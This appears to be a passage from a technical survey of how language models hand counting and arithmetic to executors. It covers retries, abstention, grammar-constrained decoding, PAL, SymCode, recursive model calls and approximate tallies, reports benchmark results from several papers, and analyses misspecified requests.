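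Executable rates from logic problems don't transfer directly to counting and subtraction. A logic translation covers every premise at once, and one inconsistent name can stop it from running, whereas `count(20; 24; 53)` is a single short line. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) gave the same models logic and arithmetic problems. After two worked examples, Qwen2.5 14B wrote requests that ran for 95 percent of school arithmetic problems but only 62 percent of FOLIO logic problems. It got only 57 percent of the arithmetic problems right, so in arithmetic, as in logic, a request that runs can still give a wrong answer.

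### Asking for another request

In *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024) had GPT-4 write programs in Prolog, a language for logical deduction. If a program fails, their system runs the model again with slightly more randomness, up to a fixed number of attempts, and keeps the answer from the first program that runs. Most failures came from errors in assigning variable names, which a new attempt can plausibly avoid.

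If each attempt runs with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.7, three attempts raise the executable rate from 70 to 97 percent. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because a question that causes one failure will often cause another. A question that keeps failing can take up to k model calls.

With this procedure, GPT-4 solved all of Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi's word problems and constraint puzzles. It solved 67 percent of a third group of problems, which required applying the rules of an invented game. This group also took the most attempts to produce a program that ran. The scores are for the whole system, so they do not measure how much the retries added.

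Pan and colleagues tried a more informative retry that gives the model its failed translation and the executor's error message. This raised the executable rate by 5 points on average. Moving a question from the fallback to the executor improves the final score only if the new request is more likely to be right than the fallback's answer.

Rewriting raised GPT-3.5's executable rate on FOLIO from 66.7 to 84.3 percent. The published totals imply that about 74 percent of the rescued translations gave the right answer, compared with about 60 percent for the fallback. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, but the rescued translations and the fallback were both right about 73 percent of the time, so rewriting barely improved accuracy. These estimates assume that rewriting left the other translations unchanged. Pan and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after repeated rounds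 even as more translations ran. An error message can reveal a missing bracket, but not that the model wrote "above" for "below".

Simple formatting errors are now rare in some newer systems. Canoğlu and Qara asked five models for proofs in a fixed data format, using the model providers' format controls where these existed. Of 4,085 responses, 34 needed a second request that included the parser's error. Two of those still failed, so the system fell back to chain of thought.

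### Declining to answer

No answer may be better than a wrong one if mistakes are expensive. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested this on 100 invented US tax cases. The model either calculated the tax directly or wrote a Prolog program from the text of the law and the facts of the case. If the program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

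They also estimated what each policy would cost per case:

- Declining costs $270, the average that Americans spend on filing their taxes.
- Overstating the tax costs the amount overpaid.
- Understating it costs 20 percent of the shortfall, if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax.
- Smaller understatements cost nothing.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average cost |
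|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | Program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Program | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 |

For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, writing programs was better in every respect. GPT-5 got 23 fewer cases right with programs than without, but its estimated cost fell by more than half because it also made 11 fewer mistakes and each refusal cost only $270. The size of that saving is uncertain because a few large errors account for most of the cost of answering directly, and the margin of error on the $299 is $288.

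If the system had fallen back on GPT-5's direct answers for the 34 declined cases, it would have needed 23 of them to be right, or 68 percent, to match GPT-5's direct score of 76. The other 11 would have been wrong, and the harm from those errors is unknown. A system should decline when the probability of an error times the average harm from an error is greater than the harm from declining.

However, a program can run and still give the wrong answer. Of the 44 programs by Llama 3.3 70B that ran, 43 gave the wrong tax, and the average cost was about $252,000 per case, compared with $270 for declining every case. Checking whether two answers agree can be a better test. When DeepSeek-R1 calculated each case twice without a program and answered only if the results agreed, it got 66 right and 12 wrong, at an average cost of $94.

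### Restricting the output to a grammar

Software can also stop a model from writing malformed requests. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, it checks at every step which tokens the notation allows next and picks only from those. After `count(20; 24`, for example, the model could continue the number, add a semicolon or close the bracket, but not end the request.

Raspanti and colleagues tested this with 13 open-weight models. The table shows results for four of them on school arithmetic problems, given two worked examples. Each cell gives the percentage without the grammar, then with it.

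| Model | Requests that ran | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45 → 98 | 18 → 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 → 100 | 30 → 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96 → 100 | 54 → 49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95 → 99 | 57 → 38 |

The grammar helped most when a model could not already write the notation. Without worked examples, none of Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic requests ran. With the grammar, 99 percent ran and 27 percent of the answers were right.

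The larger models in the table lost accuracy. For Qwen2.5 14B, the share of requests that ran rose by 4 percentage points, but the share of correct answers fell by 19, so the grammar must have spoiled requests that would otherwise have given the right answer. Raspanti and colleagues suggest that the restriction pushes a capable model away from choices that were already good. If the software rules out the token the model would have chosen, the model has to continue from a different one, and the request may end up well-formed but wrong.

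A grammar also cannot guarantee that a request will run. It can require a variable name in a certain place, but an ordinary grammar cannot check that an earlier line gave that variable a value. Canoğlu and Qara point out that companies offering models over the internet usually don't give users the control over token choice that the method needs. Several of these companies can, however, enforce a fixed data format themselves.

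For Successive Prompting, the grammar would also have to allow plain English, because a grammar limited to arithmetic requests would block questions such as who kicked the 42-yard field goal. The model could then still write a subtraction in plain English, and the parser would miss it as before.

### Failures without an error message

*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage an unrecognised operation can do. The paper tested a system that answers questions about logs of an AI agent's actions in simulated homes and software projects. If a question contains certain keywords, the system runs a fixed counter and gives the result to a language model, which also reads the log. Otherwise the model has to do the counting. Yang and colleagues asked for the same counts in two wordings.

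| Wording | Simulated homes | Software projects |
|---|---|---|
| "How many times" | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| "How often" | 46.7% | 8.3% |

The phrase "how often" did not trigger the counter. A general test might never have exposed this weakness, because removing the counter's results lowered the system's accuracy on a benchmark of 2,496 questions only from 69.8 to 69.5 percent.

The change of wording did not affect TallyMem, a companion system in which a language model writes the request. The request specifies which part of the log to search, which events to select and what to do with them. The executor looks for literal matches, which creates a different problem. If the log uses "fridge" and the request uses "refrigerator", the executor will find nothing and could report a count of 0, which looks like a valid answer.

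TallyMem therefore never treats an empty match as a verified zero. Before running a request, the executor checks that every search term occurs in the relevant field somewhere in the log and that at least one event matches the whole request. If either check fails, it discards that request and keeps any others the question needs. If a request for a list or timeline matches nothing, the executor instead retries it once with fewer filters and marks the result as relaxed.

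The rule has a drawback, because sometimes the right answer is 0. If the agent never opened the fridge, the executor cannot confirm it, and the language model has to decide from the log. The same problem could arise with a football report. An empty list of field goals may mean that a team kicked none or that the reading step missed them, and `count()` returns 0 either way.

When TallyMem does return a result, it includes the filters and the numbers of the matching log entries so that a person can check them, whereas a miscount by the language model leaves no such record. In an analysis of 214 wrong answers, the executor had supplied nothing for 66.

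Successive Prompting's loop passes on only the sub-questions and their answers, so a 3 from the executor looks the same as a 3 from the fallback. Developers who want to know whether the executor helps should record which route produced each answer. They also need the model's own answers to a sample of the questions the executor handled, because the route record gives c but not m.

Without such records, a fallback can hide a serious fault. When Lam and colleagues reran an older logic system on ProofWriter, its executable rate fell from 99 to 20 percent because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket. If the executor's answers were right 97 percent of the time and the model's own answers 85 percent, a system with a fallback would see its overall score fall only from about 97 to 87 percent, even though the executor was answering one question in five.

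## How much accuracy the hand-off adds

In 2022, Dua and colleagues removed the executor from Successive Prompting and let the language model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, do the arithmetic as well. F1 on DROP fell by 1.5 to 2 points. In later experiments with other models and tasks, the effect of using an executor ranged from a gain of more than 50 points to a loss of almost 30. An executor helps most when the model makes the right request but would have computed the wrong answer, and how often that happens varies a great deal.

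### Successive Prompting without its executor

Each GPT-J prompt included six worked examples, drawn from the questions Dua and colleagues had generated from Wikipedia tables, the 300 DROP questions they had split by hand, or both. The table shows F1 on DROP's development questions, which researchers use to test a system while building it.

| Method | Wikipedia examples | DROP examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
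| Immediate answer | 22.7 | 23.8 | 24.9 |
| Chain of thought | 25.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Successive Prompting, no executor | 27.2 | 29.3 | 29.9 |
| Successive Prompting with executor | 28.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

With its executor, Successive Prompting beat chain of thought by 3.5 to 4.6 points. More than half of that lead remained without the executor, so that part came from asking one question at a time, with fresh examples for each. The test isolates the executor fairly well, though the arithmetic sub-questions may also have changed from symbols to plain English.

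A better reader improved accuracy much more. In another test, Dua and colleagues replaced GPT-J in one or both of its roles with a smaller model, a version of Google's T5 they had trained for the task.

| Model that writes the sub-questions | GPT-J answers them | Trained model answers them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| Trained model | 31.4 | 51.3 |

Replacing only the reader raised F1 from 30.8 to 40.3, about six times the executor's gain. GPT-J did poorly on simple questions with several answers, such as which field goals the teams kicked in the first half, and the executor depends on those lists of answers. For the same reason, better sub-questions added only 0.6 points with GPT-J as the reader, but 11 points with the trained reader. The executor might also have added more with a better reader, but the ablation used only GPT-J.

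The fully trained version scored 50.2 on DROP's test questions, against 45.1 for TASE, an earlier system trained on the same material. The executor alone cannot explain this lead, because TASE also has built-in arithmetic operations. The training data mattered more than the choice of system. Adding the Wikipedia questions raised TASE's score on the development questions from 27.6 to 45.9.

Dua and colleagues also read 50 of the trained version's wrong answers. They traced 22 percent to a wrong answer to a simple question, 30 percent to a wrong sub-question, and 46 percent to kinds of reasoning that the generated examples did not cover. More exact arithmetic would not have prevented any of these errors.

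### PAL and whole programs

A model that can write computer code doesn't need a special notation for each operation. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had the model write a complete Python program for each question. An interpreter, the standard software for running Python, then acted as the executor. One of their examples asks how many vegetables someone has, and mixes the vegetables with a chair, two tables and three fridges. Slightly shortened, the program is:

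```
# leave out the furniture and the fridges
vegetables = {"potato": 2, "cauliflower": 1,
              "lettuce": 1, "cabbage": 1, "onion": 2}
answer = sum(vegetables.values())
```

The interpreter returns 7. The language model still does all the reading, including classifying a cauliflower as a vegetable and copying the quantities correctly. In the earlier notation, the first statement is S and the second is g.

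Gao and colleagues tested this on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects of one kind | 73.0 | 96.7 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Working out dates | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-HARD (the same problems with a large number) | 23.1 | 61.2 |

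The last two rows show that the gain is much larger when the arithmetic is harder. Half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which Codex could usually handle by itself. For GSM-HARD, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, and PAL's lead grew from 6.4 to 38.1 points. They also compared 25 of Codex's chains of thought with and without the large number. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so most of the failures came from the arithmetic.

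PAL lost almost 11 points on GSM-HARD. An interpreter adds seven-digit numbers as reliably as single-digit ones, so this loss must come from the programs Codex wrote or from oddities in the altered questions.

On GSM8K, Codex scored 65.6 percent with chain of thought and 72.0 percent with PAL, in which it writes a program and an interpreter runs it. That 6.4-point gain is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to add an executor. To measure the interpreter's contribution, Gao and colleagues also asked Codex to write the program and predict its output itself, which scored 23.2 percent. The difference of almost 49 points between this score and PAL's overstates what the hand-off adds, because Codex could already do much better without an interpreter by using chain of thought.

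Simpler methods can also achieve part of the gain. In earlier work, an executor that only handled the calculations in Codex's chain of thought added 2.3 points on GSM8K. When Gao and colleagues sampled 40 answers to each question and took the most common one, chain of thought rose to 78.0 percent and PAL to 80.4, so the gap shrank to 2.4 points. Some arithmetic slips presumably differ from one attempt to the next, so a vote removes them.

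PAL also requires a model that writes good code. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, did better with chain of thought, while its two successors did better with PAL. Replacing meaningful variable names with random letters and removing the comments made PAL worse than chain of thought on some tasks. The interpreter treats all names alike, but meaningful ones seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for.

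### Learning to write the request

A weak model can become much more accurate with an executor if it first learns how to use one. In *Frugal LMs Trained to Invoke Symbolic Solvers Achieve Parameter-Efficient Arithmetic Reasoning* (2024), Dutta, Pandey and colleagues used GPT-J, the model from the Successive Prompting ablation. They had the model write short requests such as `[subtract](var1, var3)`, and a parser evaluated each one and inserted the result before it continued.

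With four worked examples and this executor, GPT-J solved 9.5 percent of SVAMP, a set of short school problems. Training it on correct requests raised the score to 31.6 percent. A second round of training, which rewarded requests for having the right operations, the right number of variables and an answer close to the correct one, raised it to 40.1 percent. Since the executor was present throughout, the whole increase of about 31 points came from better requests.

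On GSM8K, whose problems are harder, GPT-J still reached only 3.5 percent accuracy. On SVAMP, only 2.3 percent of the trained model's requests were malformed, so for more than half of the problems it wrote a well-formed request that gave a wrong answer.

### Exact algebra with SymCode

Ordinary Python arithmetic often rounds, storing √2 as roughly 1.414, for example, which is a problem if the correct answer is an expression such as 2√10. *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) had models write programs that use SymPy, a Python library that does algebra on exact expressions. The programs also had to check their own results, for instance by confirming that a length is positive. In a version called SymCode+, the model receives any error message and can correct its program, usually up to two or three times.

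Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues compared this with three methods in which the model reasons in ordinary text, including chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the best of those three, then by SymCode+. The problems get harder from left to right.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 93.4 → 91.4 | 68.0 → 80.0 | 51.7 → 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64.4 → 68.8 | 36.8 → 36.8 | 23.3 → 31.7 |
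| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.4 → 93.2 | 24.8 → 38.4 | 11.6 → 21.6 |

GPT-5-nano lost slightly on the problems it could already solve and gained 12 to 13 points on the harder ones. The AIME set has only 60 problems, so its gain there was eight problems. The GPT-OSS results are harder to interpret because the model beat Llama by 24 points on MATH-500 but did only half as well as Llama on AIME. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues suggest that Llama is better at finding an approach to unusual problems, but something in the set-up may also have hurt GPT-OSS's performance, which would inflate its gain.

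They then removed parts of the system one after another and tested GPT-5-nano on AIME each time. Its score fell from 65.0 percent to 61.7 without error correction, to 58.5 without the checks as well, and to 48.3 when ordinary numerical Python replaced SymPy. The last score is slightly below that of the best text-based method. On these problems, then, numerical calculation alone brought no benefit, and exact algebra added about 10 points.

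SymCode's remaining errors were also of a different kind. With the best text-based method, 41 percent of GPT-5-nano's AIME mistakes were arithmetic slips. With SymCode, 56 percent came from misunderstanding the problem and 31 percent from using the library incorrectly. SymCode also used fewer output tokens, averaging 699 per problem compared with 2,991 for chain of thought.

### Programs that call a language model

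In Successive Prompting and PAL, the language model has to read the items before an executor can count them. This becomes difficult when there are thousands of items and each needs some judgement. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the program call a language model to read the input in small pieces.

Their system stores the user's text as a variable in Python. The main model sees only basic information about it, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to inspect the rest. That code can send any part of the text to a language model and save the reply. If the text is a long list of questions and the task is to count those that ask for a place, the code could look like this:

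```
labels = []
for line in lines:
    labels.append(model("What does this ask for? " + line))
answer = labels.count("place")
```

The language model judges one question at a time and Python counts the answers, so no model has to keep a tally over the whole list. Models lose count of even identical letters after a few dozen or a few hundred.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks from OOLONG, a test in which the answer depends on classifying nearly every line of a text. Each text was about 131,000 tokens long. GPT-5 wrote the code, and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls that code made to a language model.

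| System | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5 with code, no model calls | 36.0 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5 with code and model calls | 56.0 | $0.43 |

Code by itself made GPT-5 worse. Without model calls, the programs had to classify the lines with crude keyword rules, so Python counted accurately but from faulty labels. Adding the calls fixed the classification and raised the score by 20 points. Exact counting may still have helped, since the full system beat GPT-5 alone by 12 points, but the test does not show how much of that gain came from the counting and how much from reading in short pieces.

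The result also depended on the model. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, scored 36.0 alone, 43.5 with code and 48.0 with model calls. When Zhang and colleagues let the called models write code and make further calls themselves, Qwen3-Coder's score fell to 26.0, while GPT-5's rose slightly to 56.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread from one level of calls to the next.

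Code was most useful when the task required comparing every line with every other. A list of n lines contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 lines give 499,500. A short loop can go through that many pairs, but a model cannot practically write them all out. On a version of OOLONG that asks for all the pairs meeting some condition, GPT-5 alone had an F1 of 0.1. Code raised this to 43.9 without model calls and to 58.0 with them.

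### Do stronger models still need an executor?

In 2022, Dua and colleagues expected that later models might answer their questions without splitting them up. Something similar has happened on standard logic tests. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested four leading 2025 models on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction. Each model either reasoned by chain of thought or translated the problem for a logic program, with one attempt and no error correction.

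| Model | Average gain from the executor, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.25 |

Pan and colleagues measured gains of about 12 points for GPT-4 on two of these tests in 2023. The newer models left little room for improvement. GPT-5 alone solved 98.6 percent of the ProofWriter problems, so even a perfect executor could have added only 1.4 points. On PrOntoQA, both methods reached 100 percent.

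These tests stop at about five steps of deduction. Wang and colleagues therefore generated longer problems, and the executor's advantage returned. Chain of thought and the executor method were about equal up to five steps, but the executor method was ahead by 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 points at 10 to 13, and 14 points at 14 to 17. On the longest problems, chain of thought kept 62.2 percent of its accuracy on the shortest ones, and the executor method kept 76.7 percent.

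The executor method also became less accurate on longer problems, because the model made more mistakes translating them. If a translation was malformed, the system picked one of the three possible answers at random, so a better fallback might have widened the method's lead. The selection of problems may also have favoured chain of thought, because Wang and colleagues discarded generated problems when a language model's direct answer disagreed with the logic program's. This would have removed some of the problems models find hardest.

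All these problems were logical deductions, so the figures don't transfer directly to counting or subtraction. But the pattern is similar to PAL's results on GSM8K and GSM-HARD. As models improve, the executor's advantage disappears on the old test, then reappears on a harder one.

A 2026 revision of *Recursive Language Models* tests a stronger reasoning model, GPT-5.2, on long problems made up of many dependent parts. The table shows the percentage solved in four of the five subjects and in all five together.

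| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With code and model calls | With hints on splitting the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| All five subjects | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Code improved the overall score by 12 points but made GPT-5.2 far worse at mathematics and computer science. When Zhang and colleagues told it how to split the problems, it did better than the unaided model in every subject. Even a strong model can therefore benefit from an executor, but it can also lose accuracy by dividing the work badly, and an average over several subjects can hide both effects.

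### Fewer arithmetic errors, more logical ones

Access to code can also change how a model reasons. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without the option to run Python. They selected problems where code would help but could not provide the whole solution.

GPT-5 also judged the two versions' reasoning on problems with correct final answers. The last column shows how often it chose the solution written with access to code.

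| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Reasoning with code preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on average, mostly because of o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 had the highest score without code and still gained 4.4 points, a larger gain than four of the weaker models made, so the gain did not simply shrink as models got better.

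When models used code, the judge found fewer arithmetic errors in solutions with correct final answers. But for nearly all the models, it found more errors of logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid methods. For example, a model asked for the smallest possible value of an expression might run a program over many cases and report the smallest result. The answer may be right, but the search doesn't prove that no smaller value exists.

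Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this *tool-induced myopia*. They checked by hand 70 solutions that automatic measures had marked as high-risk and found it in 54 percent, so the share among ordinary solutions is probably lower. The error counts also rely on a single AI judge, which was one of the models under test.

This analysis covered only solutions that reached the right answer, so more logical errors did not mean more wrong answers. The two models whose reasoning the judge preferred when they used code also gained the most accuracy. The weakness in reasoning matters most when the user needs a proof. A count of field goals doesn't need one if the list is complete.

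When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat program results only as hints, its accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent, close to the 24.6 percent it had achieved without code. The judge chose the new reasoning over the old in 52.7 percent of comparisons. Further training on examples of good and bad reasoning worked better and raised accuracy slightly, to 27.6 percent.

### Keeping a running tally while the model reads

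Writing and running a program takes time, and the model has to wait for the result. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* for keeping the tally alongside the model while it reads, so that the result is ready as soon as the reading ends.

Their main example is counting how many different users appear in a long log. An exact count requires a list of every user seen so far, which grows with the log. They instead use HyperLogLog, an established method that estimates the count in a fixed amount of memory.

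HyperLogLog first converts each user's name into a random-looking string of bits, always the same string for the same name. Part of the string selects one of m small memory cells, called registers. The rest gives the name a rank r. About half of all names have rank 1, a quarter have rank 2, an eighth have rank 3, and so on. Each register M keeps the highest rank it has received:

M ← max(M, r).

High ranks are rare, so a high value suggests that the register has received many different names. A formula combines all the registers into one estimate. If a user appears again, the name gives the same register and rank, so the tally doesn't change. A program can also tally two parts of a log separately, then merge the tallies by taking the higher value in each register.

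The typical error is about 1.04/√m. With 2,048 registers, which take up 2 kilobytes, this is 2.3 percent, whatever the length of the log.

Song and colleagues tested the method on records from OOLONG. The model had to choose between two answers depending on a total, for instance on whether more than 100 users had reported an error. The first two rows below cover 94 tasks whose records fitted within the models' input limit. The last two cover a separate set of 1,200 tasks.

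| Method | Qwen 3.6 35B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the records, best prompt | 57.4% | 79.8% |
| Running tally | 96.8% | 100% |
| Running tally, larger set | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Model writes a program, larger set | 100% | 100% |

When Qwen had to work out the totals itself, it did little better than guessing between two answers, which would be right half the time. For tasks like these, 2026 models of this size still need help with counting.

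Programs were the most accurate option, but they required far more output. Qwen generated an average of 1,260 tokens per task when writing programs and Gemma generated 209, while each generated about 2 when given the tally. The tally therefore makes most sense for long streams of records where speed and memory matter and a small error is acceptable. A 2 percent error doesn't change a yes-or-no decision unless the true number is close to the threshold.

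The approximation explains only part of Qwen's lower score. On 3,969 tasks, Qwen was right 89.0 percent of the time with the estimate and 93.0 percent with the exact total, so it sometimes chose wrongly even when given the correct number.

The experiment also left out finding and classifying the records, the hardest part of many counting questions, because the users and categories came from labels already in the data. Song and colleagues describe the tally as "model-side", but ordinary code updates it during reading and the language model itself stays unchanged. The tally is therefore closer to an approximate executor than to a network that has learned to count.

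Each new kind of calculation also needs its own update rule. The current version can estimate how many distinct items there are, how much groups overlap and how often an item occurs, but it cannot sort or subtract dates. Song and colleagues accept that exact storage or an executor may be better for small tasks that need exact numbers, such as counting the field goals in one match.

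## Correct execution of the wrong request

Song and colleagues started from records that were already labelled correctly, but usually a language model has to identify what to count, and it may make mistakes.

If a question asks for g(S), a misspecified request runs but uses items other than S or an operation other than g. This can happen in four ways, which sometimes overlap.

| What is wrong | Example |
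|---|---|
| Items | Counting the field goals of the whole game when the question asks about the first half |
| Operation | Subtracting a number of people from 100, as if it were a percentage |
| Boundary | Including steps 6 and 9 when the question means only the steps between them |
| Fit | Comparing years to find out which of two events in the same year came first |

The same problems occur in systems that query databases. *TAHOE* (2026) separates queries that the database rejects from queries that run but return the wrong data. Its example of the second kind is a query ending in `LIMIT 1`, which returns a single row even if several rows tie for first place and the user wanted all of them. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a test built from flawed questions, has a category for questions that go beyond what the database and its query language can express. In *From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (2026),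 most of the system's own errors arose in planning. For instance, the planner sometimes searched for the status "inactive" when the right value was "extinct".

### Two departures in 1905

One of the passages that Dua and colleagues print is about Korean immigrants who left the port of Chemulpo in 1905, took a train to Veracruz, and boarded another boat there. The question is which of the two ports they left first. The trained version of Successive Prompting asked for the year of each departure, got 1905 both times, and wrote

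`if_then(1905 < 1905; Chemulpo; Veracruz)`.

Since 1905 is not less than 1905, the executor took the second branch and returned Veracruz. The right answer is Chemulpo.

Listing the ports in the other order or replacing < with ≤ would have produced the right answer by luck, but neither change would have fixed the request. The passage gives the order with the word "after", and the model lost that information when it turned both departures into years. An executor with a separate result for ties could at least have reported that the years did not settle the question. The system could then have sent the question back to the language model, which can read the word "after".

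The two methods without an executor both answered Chemulpo, but Dua and colleagues mark the reasoning of both as wrong. One method had generated a question about whether "Chemulpo is greater than Veracruz". The executor's strictness was a disadvantage on this question, because a language model can still give the answer that the passage suggests despite a meaningless comparison.

### Subtracting from 100

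In one example from Successive Prompting, a language model given worked examples in its prompt was asked how many personnel were not civil servants. It repeated this question as its first sub-question and answered 1,176, which was the number who were civil servants. It then calculated the difference between 100 and 1,176 as 1111. An executor would have corrected the subtraction to 1,076, but not the wrong answer to the sub-question.

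Dua and colleagues describe how a model can wrongly include subtraction from 100 in a request. The system chooses worked examples by the wording of the question, without looking at the passage. The word "not" brings up examples such as the percentage of people who were not German, where subtracting from 100 is correct. The model then copies that subtraction when a question asks for a number of people rather than a percentage.

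Exact arithmetic would have brought the answer to 1,076, which is still 18 more than the correct 1,058.

A simple check could catch some of these requests. If the model had written `not(1176)`, a program could have rejected it, because a percentage of a whole cannot exceed 100. But `diff(100; 1176)` is an ordinary subtraction, and nothing in it shows that the 100 came from a question about percentages. The trained version avoided the problem by requesting the total first and then writing `diff(2234; 1176)`.

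### A right total from a wrong list

The list of football opponents that names Portsmouth twice and omits Liverpool is a wrong request that produced a correct result. It comes from the training examples that Dua and colleagues generated, so it doesn't show how often a model makes this mistake.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for the error in a count. If S* is the intended set and S the set that the request selects, then

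|S| − |S*| = (number of extra items) − (number of missing items).

Here the second Portsmouth is extra and Liverpool is missing, so the error in the total is 1 − 1 = 0. If the executor removed duplicates before counting, the same request would return 4. Any later step that used the names instead of the total would also go wrong.

### Fifty wrong answers from each version

Dua and colleagues classified 50 wrong answers from the version that relies on worked examples the same way they classified the trained version's wrong answers. The table compares the two.

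| Cause of the wrong answer | Worked examples | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a simple question | 40% | 22% |
| Wrong sub-question | 30% | 30% |
| Kind of reasoning that the generated examples did not cover | 28% | 46% |

These figures are shares of each version's errors, and the trained version made fewer errors overall. We can roughly estimate the number of errors by treating the two versions' F1 scores, about 31 and 51, as percentages of correct answers. On this estimate, further training mostly improved the reading. Per 100 questions, wrong answers to simple questions fell from about 28 to 11, wrong sub-questions fell from about 21 to 15, and errors from uncovered reasoning stayed at around 20.

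Arithmetic errors have no separate row. A slip such as 1111 would presumably count as a wrong answer to a simple question. The other two rows, which account for more than half of the errors in both versions, cover errors in what the system asked for.

One question asks in which two quarters Stephen Gostkowski kicked only one field goal. To answer it, a system has to count his field goals in each quarter and keep the quarters with a count of 1, a combination the generated examples did not include. The version with worked examples replied "38 and 24", which are distances in yards, and the trained version named only the second quarter.

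Dua and colleagues also read 50 correct answers from each version. The sub-questions were faulty in six of them for the version with worked examples and in two for the trained version. Most of the faulty sub-questions repeated the original question. A model can answer "Who made the longest field goal?" without comparing anything if the passage mentions only one field goal.

### How small omissions add up

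Suppose that a model has to find 50 items in a long document, and that it finds each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that it finds them all is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

An executor would therefore count a complete list only about 60 percent of the time, even though the model is 99 percent accurate on each item. For the list to be complete 95 percent of the time, the model would need to find each item about 99.9 percent of the time.

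A maximum is much less sensitive to omissions. If the 50 values all differ, it is right 99 percent of the time.

Extra items make the count harder to interpret because omissions and additions sometimes cancel. Suppose the document also contains 50 similar items that don't belong on the list, and the model includes each with probability 0.01. The list is then exactly right about 37 percent of the time, but the count is right about 47 percent of the time. About a fifth of the correct counts would come from incorrect lists.

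Real errors are not independent. In *WideSearch* (2025), AI systems searched the web and filled in large tables, such as a 533-row table of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025. The systems' F1 scores for individual table entries ranged from about 41 to 62, and no system produced a completely correct table in more than 5.1 percent of attempts. The average table had well over 900 entries, so if errors had been spread evenly, practically no table would have been entirely right. Evidently some tables were much easier than others. The scores are a poor guide to how well current models extract items from a single document, because they come from 2025 models that also had to find the web pages. But a count can likewise be wrong even when most of the entries behind it are right.

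### Requests in TallyMem

TallyMem, a system Yang and colleagues built to answer questions about an AI agent's log, lets people see whether an error comes from choosing the events or from counting them.

Before anyone asks a question, the system turns the log into a *ledger*, a table with one row for each step. Each row records the step number, the tool the agent used, the action, the objects it acted on, the outcome, and any changes. An ordinary program fills in the fields it can copy from the log. A language model adds the objects, outcomes and changes, and must support each outcome with a quotation from the log.

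When a question comes in, the model writes up to four requests. Each has a range of steps I, a filter φ and an operation. The filter names one or more fields and gives a list of search terms for each. A row passes if, for every named field, at least one of the terms occurs in it. The selected steps are

S = {i in I : row i passes φ}.

The executor then applies one of six operations to S. It can count the steps, count them by tool, object or outcome, list them, return the first, return the last, or arrange them as a timeline for each object. The language cannot do arithmetic on values, such as subtracting one attendance figure from another, and it cannot join two tables.

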